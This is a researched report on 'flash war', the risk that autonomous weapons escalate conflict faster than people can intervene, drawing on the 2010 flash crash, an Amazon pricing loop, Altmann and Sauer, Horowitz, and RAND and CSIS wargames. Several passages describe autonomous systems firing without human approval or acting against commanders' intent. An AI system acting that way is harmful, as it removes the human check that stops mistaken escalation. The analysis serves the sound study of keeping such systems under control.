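# Wargames and Research on Machine-Speed Escalation from Autonomous Weapons

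## What a flash war is and how it can be studied

A flash war is a hypothetical conflict that automated systems start or widen by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. The idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. Paul Scharre did much to popularize it. He is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on such weapons and later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The worry is that two governments that don't want to fight could station autonomous weapons within reach of each other, and that the weapons could exchange fire before any officer understands what set them off. No flash war has been recorded, so researchers rely on wargames, experiments, accidents with existing weapons, and analogies,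 most commonly to the stock market.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The term "flash war" comes from "flash crash", a sudden stock market crash. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre wrote that flash crashes were bad enough and that a flash war "would be downright disastrous". The best-known flash crash was on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes.

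The official account, by the two US agencies that regulate futures and share trading, begins with a single large order. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale took. This rule created a feedback loop, because the program sold faster when other traders' buying and selling raised the volume.

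High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first, but such firms do not hold large positions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries in this market never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while 75,000 were on sale. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports the regulators' finding that fast traders passed more than 27,000 contracts among themselves within seconds. This made the market look busy, although few new buyers were coming in. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

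At that second an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no sale went through. The exchange then reopened with an auction, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back where it had been. The pause worked by giving buyers time to come back. It cannot have worked by switching off the selling program that began the trouble, because that program kept running until 2:51, while the market was rising.

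The pause covered only the futures. In individual shares and funds, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. The often-mentioned "circuit breakers" came later. CNNMoney (2010) reported that regulators approved them in June, and that they would halt trading in a stock across all US markets for five minutes if its price swung 10 per cent within five minutes.

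It is still debatable how much the algorithms contributed to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every account's trades, found that the fastest traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) noted that the US Justice Department indicted a London trader in 2015 for manipulating the market, and he claimed only that automated trading had at least made the crash worse. This evidence weakens the popular account of programs going out of control together, but it arguably makes the crash a closer parallel for war, because no program had to malfunction.

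### From trading programs to weapons

Scharre applies two features of the crash to the battlefield. Competitors keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the systems will interact, and the interaction can do serious damage before a supervisor can react. He also notes that the analogy fails in one respect, because markets have regulators, whereas in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". One could add that the five-second pause worked because every E-mini trade goes through one exchange, and two hostile navies share no system that could pause them both.

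In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre judged a flash war between physical machines "probably not that plausible", because ships and vehicles move slowly enough for people to begin to react. He was more worried about cyberspace, where programs can interact in milliseconds. In a later interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described a physical version as several decades away, with swarms of thousands of drones on both sides of a front and human commanders adjusting the general guidance like a coach on the sidelines.

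The talk also contains a more modest example. The Chinese navy once took an American underwater drone out of the South China Sea, and gave it back after Washington protested. Suppose a Chinese robot did the grabbing, Scharre said, and the American machine carried an instruction to shoot at anything that tried to seize it. For an incident like that to become a flash war, four things have to happen:

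1. Weapons on both sides may fire without a person's approval.
2. One side's system misreads an event or overreacts to it.
3. The other side's system answers with force.
4. The exchange outruns human correction.

The chain requires all four links to occur. If each had an even chance of following from the one before, the full chain would occur one time in sixteen. If either navy requires an officer to approve every shot, the incident ends with a damaged robot and an angry complaint.

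At least 30 countries already have air and missile defences with an automatic mode. In that mode, the Phalanx gun on American warships shoots at any incoming object whose altitude, speed and radar signature meet set criteria. Such weapons protect ships and bases from missiles, and Scharre writes that militaries have seldom used the automatic modes in conflict. He expects two pressures to widen the use of autonomous weapons. One is that an enemy can jam the radio link to an uncrewed vehicle, so its designers must decide in advance what it may do alone. The other is rivalry. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster.

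### Drones, autonomy and the vocabulary of escalation

In this report, a drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person flies remotely. A person also picks the target and decides to fire. By contrast, the Israeli Harpy can circle over a wide area for up to two and a half hours, looking for enemy radars and attacking those it finds, and the people who launch it need not know where the radars are. People constantly confuse drones with autonomous weapons. Scharre recalled that convincing delegates that drones were not the subject took up the first year of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, points out that even specialists disagree about where the line falls. The difference matters for the evidence because some of the best experiments, including the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg's on drone shootdowns,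 concern aircraft that people fly.

Scharre sorts human control into three kinds. With a person "in the loop", the machine stops and waits for approval. With a person "on the loop", it continues unless somebody halts it. With a person "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time. A flash war could begin under on-the-loop control if the supervisor takes longer to notice and understand a failure than the weapon takes to do damage. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop looking for errors, lengthens that delay.

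Escalation is a rise in the intensity or geographic scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the American research organisation RAND, adds that the rise must cross a threshold that at least one of the parties considers significant. Governments often escalate on purpose, but the flash war literature is mostly about inadvertent and accidental escalation. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but crosses a threshold it did not know about or did not mean to cross. Accidental escalation follows from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a bomb hitting the wrong target.

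Autonomous weapons fit this division awkwardly. If a faulty sensor makes a ship's gun fire, the escalation is accidental. If a captain switches the gun to automatic as a precaution and the other navy takes that as preparation for an attack, it is inadvertent. But a weapon may also do exactly what it was programmed to do in a situation its programmers never imagined. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Scharre wrote that such an act would not be a malfunction, but would not be what a commander wanted either. They gave the example of an order to troops in a disputed area: defend our claims, but don't start a war. A soldier can act on such an order, but Horowitz and Scharre thought that even the most advanced AI systems of the time could not.

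Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side's leaders feel pressed to strike first. It is weak when a government fears losing its weapons unless it uses them early. RAND saw this danger in new nuclear powers, which at first lack a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Autonomous weapons could weaken crisis stability without any exchange between machines, by making leaders believe that whoever fires first will win. A war that started this way would not be a flash war, because humans would have decided to fire.

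### What counts as evidence

Direct evidence is scarce because militaries have little experience of automatic modes in combat, and Scharre cites no case of two hostile autonomous forces meeting. Militaries can test their own weapons but not the enemy's software. Machines have fought machines in trials. At the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Scharre watched two swarms of ten small foam drones fight each other, and a Pentagon research agency ran a contest in which computers attacked each other's networks and repaired their own. Because the organisers had set the machines to fight, such trials can teach tactics but provide little evidence about whether two patrols would start a war by accident.

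The rarity of accidents is a further difficulty. Scharre imagines a weapon that tests show will hit friendly forces once in 10,000 encounters. Over a million encounters it would cause about a hundred such accidents, even though the rate sounds safe.

**Real incidents** are useful to study because the weapons and the stakes were real. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system misidentified a British Tornado as a radar-seeking missile, the operators accepted the identification, and the battery shot the aircraft down. The next day an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto his plane. Little more than a week later, a Patriot battery gave a false missile warning. Its operator brought it to readiness, apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode, and it fired and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. These cases show a system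 misreading an event, and the F-16 case shows how quickly the other party may respond, although there a human pilot made the response. They also show people stopping the system before it could do more harm. Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft, a high proportion, but the numbers are far too small to support predictions.

Near misses are even harder to interpret. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that language models seem able to weigh context and stakes, unlike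 the hard-coded programs he had in mind. A single incident can't settle that disagreement, and no one can know what Moscow would have done if Petrov had passed the warning on.

**Open-ended wargames** let researchers examine wars that have not happened. In the common seminar form, a team discusses and answers a scripted scenario without a live opponent. Other games, such as the one RAND ran with autonomous weapons, put teams against each other. Their main strength is that they can produce outcomes nobody expected. In 2004 a US Air Force game escalated out of control, to the surprise of both the players and the people running it, and the Air Force commissioned *Dangerous Thresholds* as a result. But a single game can show only that a path is possible, not how likely it is. If a game runs once and ends in war, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of war within the game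 runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, add that organisers often run a design only once, with players of similar background, and that umpires who decide the outcome of moves bring in their own biases. The players also think at human speed, so such a game can explore how people respond to what machines have done, but the umpires usually make up the exchange between the machines.

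**Wargames with treatment and control groups** repeat one scenario many times and change a single factor. Organisers randomly assign players to a version with the factor (the treatment) or without it (the control), so a clear difference in behaviour is evidence that the factor caused it. Letchford and colleagues built SIGNAL, a game between three fictional countries, to test whether adding certain specialised nuclear weapons made players more likely to use nuclear arms. Thousands of people had played it by 2022. These games are less realistic because the scenario has to be simple enough to isolate a cause. The results measure how much the factor changed these players' behaviour in this game, not how often real governments would go to war.

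**Survey experiments** are simpler still. Each respondent reads one of several versions of a short scenario and chooses a response. Researchers can reach far more people this way and measure small differences between versions. Letchford and colleagues list the usual doubts: whether the right people are answering, whether they noticed the detail under study, and whether a few paragraphs can convey a crisis. Survey experiments are also limited for studying flash war because respondents usually face no opponent who reacts to their choices, so the conflict can't escalate through repeated exchanges.

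**Argument and analogy** have to cover what the other methods leave out, above all how two autonomous forces would interact at machine speed. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made the best-known case of this sort in 2017. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* argues that making educated guesses now carries less risk than waiting for the technology to mature. Reasoning can show what each step toward a flash war requires, even for weapons that nobody has built, but it cannot show how often such wars would happen. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. They were judging a vehicle that their own agency had built and flown, while anyone estimating the chance of a flash war also has to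 guess how the enemy's systems work.

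## The theoretical case for and against machine-speed escalation

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue step by step that autonomous weapons could start a war nobody wanted. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of such weapons, and their article ends with a call for a ban. They set aside existing automatic defences like the Phalanx gun and focus on weapons that would operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings and could attack vehicles, buildings and people.

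### From faster weapons to an unwanted war

A remotely flown drone loses up to a few seconds while signals travel to its operator and back, and perhaps minutes if the operator has to think. A drone that decides for itself avoids both delays, which gives it an advantage over an otherwise equal opponent. Altmann and Sauer expect this advantage to pressure countries to remove people from the decision, even those that would rather keep them in it. In 2016 Robert Work said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events move too fast for people to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider.

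Altmann and Sauer also expected the weapons to spread easily. Many of the parts come from civilian industry, including the laser sensors in self-driving cars, which had recently fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The autonomy itself is mostly software, which rivals can copy or steal. Ten countries had armed drones by 2016, up from two in 2001, and Altmann and Sauer thought any country developing such drones could also give them some autonomy.

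Suppose two of these countries expect war and have stationed swarms close together. A swarm that waits to be attacked may be destroyed before it can fire, so the software on each side has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, by evading or shooting back. Those signs could be false. Altmann and Sauer mention sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other swarm, and a simple malfunction. The two sides can't rehearse the encounter beforehand, and Altmann and Sauer consider it technically impossible to foresee every outcome. No authority above the two states could halt the shooting the way the Chicago exchange halted trading in the 2010 flash crash.

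The decision to shoot back is probably the weakest step in the argument. Altmann and Sauer describe future swarms as cheap and disposable. A commander who loses one has lost little, and so has less reason to program it to fire at the first possible sign of attack. They also report that supporters of autonomous weapons argue a machine can hold its fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation. There is more reason to fire early if the swarm is guarding something valuable, such as an aircraft carrier, or if nothing else can stop the other swarm.

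Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to adversaries who both have autonomous weapons. If only one side has them, no second program can react to the first and create a feedback loop. Between two such adversaries, they write, the risk of escalation goes up, but escalation need not follow under all conditions.

### Two booksellers and a $23.7 million textbook

Altmann and Sauer cite a pricing accident on Amazon as evidence that interacting programs do escalate out of control. The biologist Michael Eisen, who watched it happen, recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that a researcher in his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

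The sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each used a pricing rule that makes sense by itself. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be the cheapest. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a margin because it would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

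A full round multiplies the price by the product of the two numbers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price therefore rose by nearly 27 per cent a day, and after *n* rounds a starting price *P* had become *P* × 1.2684ⁿ. Because the product is greater than 1, the price grows without limit, doubling about every three days. A book that starts at an ordinary $135 passes $23.7 million after 51 rounds, or about seven weeks. If the product had been exactly 1, the price would have stayed the same, and if it had been less, the price would have fallen towards zero. If profnath had undercut its rival by 22 per cent instead of 0.17 per cent, the product would have been 0.991 and the same two programs would have lowered the price.

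The price peaked on 18 April 2011. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath then noticed it. The next day profnath was asking $106.23. Bordeebook's program, still working exactly as before, soon set its price at $134.97, again 1.27 times profnath's.

This supports Altmann and Sauer's point about interaction, since neither program malfunctioned. It is much weaker evidence about speed. The loop repeated only once a day, so either seller could have stopped it on any evening, but it continued because nobody was watching.

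### What could break the loop between weapons

The same arithmetic can describe two armed forces. Suppose one side's software responds to each salvo by firing *a* times as many missiles as it detects, and the other side's fires *b* times as many. The exchange grows if *a* × *b* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less. But missiles run out and take time to arrive, whereas a seller can enter a higher price at no cost.

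The first limit on an automated exchange of fire is ammunition, which ensures that the exchange ends, but not before the two navies have fought a battle. For example, two ships carry 100 missiles each, and each is programmed to answer every salvo with one twice as large. One of them fires a single missile by mistake. The salvos go 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, and then the second ship should answer with 128 but has only 58 left. It fires those, the first ship answers with its last 15, and the exchange stops after nine salvos with all 200 missiles gone.

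Travel time helps more, at least over long distances. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers roughly a kilometre per second. From 300 kilometres away it takes about five minutes to arrive, and a captain might use that time to ask whether the launch was a mistake. From five kilometres away it takes about five seconds, so it matters that the swarms Altmann and Sauer describe are close together. Distance also doesn't help if the software fires as soon as it detects a launch, because it can then return fire before anything has landed.

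Designers could also cap the response. Eisen noted that neither pricing program had a "sanity check", and a weapon could have one, such as a rule that it never fires back more than it received. The cap would have to allow for bad sensors. If both sides fire back 80 per cent of what they detect, the exchange should fade when their sensors are accurate. But if the sensors on both sides overcount incoming missiles by 30 per cent, each side fires back 104 per cent of what was actually fired at it, the product of the two ratios is about 1.08, and the exchange grows.

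Requiring human approval limits escalation the most, because a person who refuses to fire stops the loop at its first step, however large the multipliers are. It also slows a military's response the most. Physical limits such as ammunition and travel time apply automatically, but a military has to choose to adopt caps and human checks, and competition gives it a reason not to.

### People as the brake

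The best evidence for human checks comes from false alarms about nuclear attack. The United States and the Soviet Union had several during the Cold War, and there were more afterwards. Stanislav Petrov dismissed one in 1983, and another began when someone accidentally fed training tapes into a warning system. Altmann and Sauer stress that people double-checked and held back in all these cases. They had time because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow also had a hotline.

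This perfect record offers limited reassurance, because a single failure might have left few people alive to study it. Petrov's decision was also a close call. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that the system gave its warning the "highest" confidence, with a siren and a red screen flashing "launch". Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and relied partly on a gut feeling.

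Another officer might have believed what the screen showed. In flight-simulator experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid made more mistakes than people without one. They missed problems that the aid did not flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training. Horowitz and colleagues describe similar deference in the American Patriot units that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Operators had the final say over firing, but Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

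Automation bias can therefore cause escalation even without a fully autonomous weapon. The machine misclassifies an event, a person approves the shot, and the enemy responds to what is now a real attack. This is slower than a flash war, and officers on the other side may still stop it. Even so, automation bias makes a rule requiring human approval a weaker safeguard than it appears, particularly if the person has only seconds to decide and the machine has nearly always been right before.

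### Reasons to strike first

Besides the risk of unintended war, Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons would tempt governments to attack on purpose, including by surprise. Uncrewed weapons keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, which lowers the political risk of using force. They could also be cheap. The Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones in October 2016 and planned to 3D-print later ones in large batches. A swarm is hard to stop because it can attack from many directions at once.

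Altmann and Sauer concede that none of these features is radically new by itself, and that a low price alone does not make a government more likely to use a weapon. But they think the three together favour whoever attacks first. A very small drone could carry at most a few hundred grams, but that is enough to kill a political leader or wreck an antenna. The possibility of such an attack would make a nuclear power more nervous, even if the attack had little chance of disarming it.

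Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who later wrote with Scharre on AI and stability, looked at the same problem from the perspective of the side that fears attack. In 2019 he published an article called *When Speed Kills* and gave a talk on it at Oxford. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes his focus on how autonomous weapons may speed up operations and may reduce human control over battlefield choices. He asked how these two characteristics would affect both arms races and crises.

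Speed matters in arms races because a military that reacts more slowly than its rival risks losing, however good its officers are. Reduced human control adds uncertainty because an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from outside. A cautious government may therefore assume that its rival's weapons are more autonomous than they are, and hurry to catch up.

In a crisis, speed can also make leaders fear a quick defeat. In another talk, summarised by Sullivan in *NTI Seminar*, Horowitz pointed out that a country fighting at machine speed can lose a war sooner as well as win it sooner. Leaders of a nuclear power who fear a quick defeat might automate their ability to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues add that such a government, if it expected a disarming attack, could also put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let commanders in the field decide to launch, or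 plan to strike before the enemy does. All of these steps are meant to protect the country, but they make it easier for a mistake to end in nuclear use.

This can happen even if the weapons don't work as well as leaders fear. That arguably makes it a more immediate danger than a flash war, but the remedy is also more familiar, because leaders who act from fear can still talk to each other.

### Why militaries may hold back

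Horowitz returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), after two years as a Pentagon official working on emerging capabilities. He sets out the cases for and against worry, mainly for nuclear weapons. He objects that many pessimistic arguments assume militaries will act against their own interests. Militaries want systems that work, and they test them strictly. Leaders want to control escalation themselves, so they have little reason to give that power to a machine. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

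These reasons are weaker for the swarms that Altmann and Sauer discuss. Horowitz and colleagues expected states to accept more autonomy in conventional weapons than in nuclear ones. Strict testing also helps less, because a military has no access to the enemy's software. This uncertainty could make commanders cautious, as Horowitz suggests, or lead them to decide that a slow weapon is the greater risk.

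Leaders may also sometimes gain from giving up control, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window to show that he cannot swerve. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) tested this idea with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries against certain kinds of military help. The researchers randomly varied whether the threat was vague, explicitly nuclear, or explicitly nuclear and backed by an automated launch system. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones, and respondents were more willing to give in to them. All three studies also found some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or more effective, though the results were not consistent. The experiments measured how the targets of a threat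 react, not whether any government would build such a system, but they still weaken the assumption that leaders always want to keep control.

Horowitz also argues that faster machines could give people more time. If an algorithm recognises a missile launch sooner, a president has longer to consider the response and may be less likely to act on a false warning. This is plausible for a ballistic missile that takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, where two extra minutes would help. But when swarms are a few kilometres apart, the whole flight lasts seconds, and a better sensor would save too little time for a person to use.

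He also doubts that fast conventional wars would damage nuclear stability as much as his earlier argument implies. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat and for decisions under time pressure. He makes an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack on one could put the other at risk.

Horowitz thinks the risk a government takes will depend on how confident it is in its second-strike capability. A country that is sure of it gains little from an automated system that might fail, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war has more reason to accept that risk. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as more likely to be tempted, and he connects Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its conventional weakness against the United States. Authoritarian rulers may have a further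 motive, since automation would let them rely less on people who might disobey an order or join a coup. If he is right, anything that makes a weak nuclear power feel less secure, including a rival's swarms, would also make it more willing to automate.

The danger may also change with experience. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, when automation bias is at its worst, then too little, and finally closer to what its performance warrants. Too little trust can be harmful too. In the American Civil War, Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked, and research suggests that this hurt their army. A commander who distrusts a good warning system might likewise miss its evidence that an alarm is false. Horowitz presents the sequence as a rough model, and some technologies skip the first stage.

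Militaries have only begun to use AI at scale, and he writes that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about its effect on nuclear stability. He expects the coming years to show whether insecure nuclear powers do automate more.

### A ban, or rules for accidents

Altmann and Sauer did not want to wait for such evidence and proposed a treaty against deploying or using weapons that take life-and-death decisions out of human hands. It would ban a practice but not the technology, much as the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons left other military lasers legal. They rejected a narrower deal that would limit encounters between swarms and forbid targeting nuclear weapons, because they thought states with autonomous weapons would never accept the loss of capability. That objection seems to apply even more strongly to the full ban they proposed.

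Checking compliance would be difficult, because a government could turn autonomy on or off by changing the software minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer suggest that each weapon should carry a "glass box" that keeps secure records of its sensor data and the commands it received. A government accused of cheating would have to produce the records. This might deter violations, but it could not stop an exchange already under way.

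Talks on such a treaty take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement whose members meet in Geneva. Altmann and Sauer report that 19 governments had called for a ban by April 2017, and that Israel and the United States were the main governments arguing that the weapons could have military benefits.

Horowitz suggests a more modest measure, an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Cold War agreement that the American and Soviet navies used to avoid misunderstandings at sea. Countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify each other of accidents. He thinks the original reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and expects a new one to work best in peacetime. Governments would find it hard to prove that a software failure was an accident, and may not want to reveal how their systems work. Such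 an agreement couldn't interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds, but it could help in the hours afterwards, when two governments have to decide whether to treat the damage as an attack.

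## Wargames between adversaries with AI and autonomous weapons

Altmann, Sauer and Horowitz reasoned about how two automated forces might drive each other into war. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran at RAND about this problem. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the central question was whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if militaries make decisions at that speed. The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons.

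### How the RAND game unfolded

An article published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan recounts the game move by move. China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. The attack achieved little because China's carriers were not modern enough to depend much on the system.

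Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched. Next, China's AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. This bewildered the American players, who saw no point in it, and the blockade failed.

China then switched to unrestricted submarine operations and used AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their autonomous aircraft. Nobody had died yet, but Japan and the United States decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

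China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus. Missile defences stopped only part of it, and the fleets withdrew out of range with some damage and casualties. China declared victory and the game ended, although the American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

### Was speed the cause?

RAND lists among its findings that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the interview, Wong says more broadly that the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The moves fit her description better than they fit the finding about speed. The one-ship blockade surprised people, but a blockade is slow, and the Americans had plenty of time to consider it. The autonomous aircraft may have been shot down quickly, but people then decided to sink the submarine.

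The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article attributes the escalation mainly to misperception. Nobody on the American side understood the blockade's purpose. China may have thought its submarine campaign carried little risk because the cargo ship and the aircraft were uncrewed, and so it crossed a line it had not recognised. This is inadvertent escalation in the strict sense, but it could have happened just as easily over several weeks.

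People also have to decide what the machines do in a tabletop game. Another RAND team did this openly in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), changing the rules and engagement statistics of a commercial game to allow for fully autonomous combat vehicles. The team was studying combat performance, not escalation, but in both cases the machines' behaviour is an input to the game.

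The accident probability that designers choose can strongly affect a wargame's outcome. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each turn that an autonomous ship fires at a harmless target. Over six turns, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 per cent. If the designers choose 2 per cent instead, it falls to about 11 per cent, even if the players behave identically in both versions.

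A finding that the machines started an escalation may therefore only reflect an assumption in the rules. The players' reactions are better evidence because the designers can't write them in advance.

### Autonomy as a signal

Players in the RAND game put their systems on different autonomy settings, giving up some control to signal resolve and commitment. Altmann and Sauer had expected competition over speed to push people out of the decision.

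In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Steven Sacks (2023), a Marine Corps reserve officer, worked out when such a message could succeed. He imagined a naval blockade by autonomous ships that attack anything coming within a set distance. The blockade is most stable if the ships reliably do what the defender says they will and the approaching navy knows it. If the ships are reliable but the navy doesn't know it, the navy may sail into an attack it would have avoided. If the navy believes the threat but the ships are unreliable, the defender is bluffing.

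A government can announce that it has switched its weapons to full autonomy, but it is hard to convince the other side, because the government could be lying. China's players saw the exercise around the Senkakus and did nothing, which could mean that they were deterred, were unimpressed, or attached no importance to the settings.

Even when the signal works, sending it removes the person who could have stopped a mistaken shot. A government would send it at the tensest moment of a crisis, when a mistaken shot would do the most harm.

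### When people are aboard

Before the game, Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring much. But she told RAND's interviewer that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the game was different afterwards.

RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Sacks cites the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who compared troops stationed abroad to a plate-glass window that an attacker has to shatter, making a response almost certain. The United States sent a brigade to West Berlin in 1961 for this purpose. Destroying an uncrewed aircraft is much less likely to bring a response, and China's players destroyed several before anyone killed a person. But once deterrence has failed, having a crew aboard makes escalation worse, as shown by the missile attack that followed the loss of the submarine.

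Players did not necessarily see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker security commitment. This seems to conflict with the finding on deterrence, but both could be true if an ally feels just as well protected by uncrewed ships while an enemy feels freer to shoot at them.

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, RAND concluded from these observations that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and the forces on the battlefield are mostly machines, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. In the game, Japan and the United States were close to the safer arrangement, and China was close to the more dangerous one. However, the safer arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting while China chose when to escalate.

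One game is weak evidence for this rule. China differed from its opponents in its aims as well as its command system. It began by announcing that it would impose its will, and a player with that goal might have escalated under any command system. Erik Lin-Greenberg's experiments with drones test the effect of having a crew more directly.

RAND also lists, as an implication of its work, that machines are likely to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. Sacks makes the stronger claim that recent wargames have demonstrated that autonomous systems are worse at reading signals. He adds that programmers often tell these systems to decide fast and exploit openings.

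The expectation is plausible because many conciliatory signals involve doing less, such as slowing down, turning away or holding fire. When the American and Japanese fleets pulled back, China's players took it as a victory. Software built to exploit openings might have classified the retreating fleets as easier targets.

### An experiment with known and unknown AI

*Algorithmic Stability*, a 2024 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argued that nobody had tested the hypotheses about AI and escalation. It said existing research had not gone beyond literature reviews, alternative scenarios and "illustrative" wargames, which are better for gaining perspective than for evaluating strategy. RAND's game was illustrative in this sense, and RAND called its own report exploratory. To test the hypotheses, CSIS designed its games, held in early 2023, as a randomised experiment.

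The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for Green, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. Green and Purple both had a second-strike capability. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that Purple had AI, not how Purple used it.

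Purple's moves were scripted, and it escalated whatever the players did:

- **Round one** was a crisis between Purple and Orange. Each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, which covered diplomacy, information, economic pressure and military action.
- **Round two** began with about 40 Purple cruise missiles aimed at an Orange airfield and naval base. Half got through, and the attack killed as many as 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers.
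- **Round three** brought conventional strikes on Green itself, including its early-warning radars, and a threat to use nuclear weapons.

In round one, CSIS found no significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose or in how escalatory those responses were on average. Nobody relied on military options alone. The spread of responses hinted at a difference, with players who knew Purple's AI choosing the mildest signals ten times, against four in the other group. Players facing unknown AI chose more mid-level responses (60 per cent of their choices, against 36 per cent), and seemed to be testing what Purple could do. The percentages imply about 39 choices per group, and each player made three, so the contrast comes from roughly 13 people in each group.

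The groups' preferred targets did not differ significantly either. Players who knew Purple's AI leaned towards attacking the systems that process information and support decisions, hoping to slow the crisis. The others leaned towards attacking weapons, and some of them worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and make bad advice worse. The American players in RAND's game had opened with almost exactly this kind of attack. Both groups also gave similar estimates of nuclear risk on a six-point scale.

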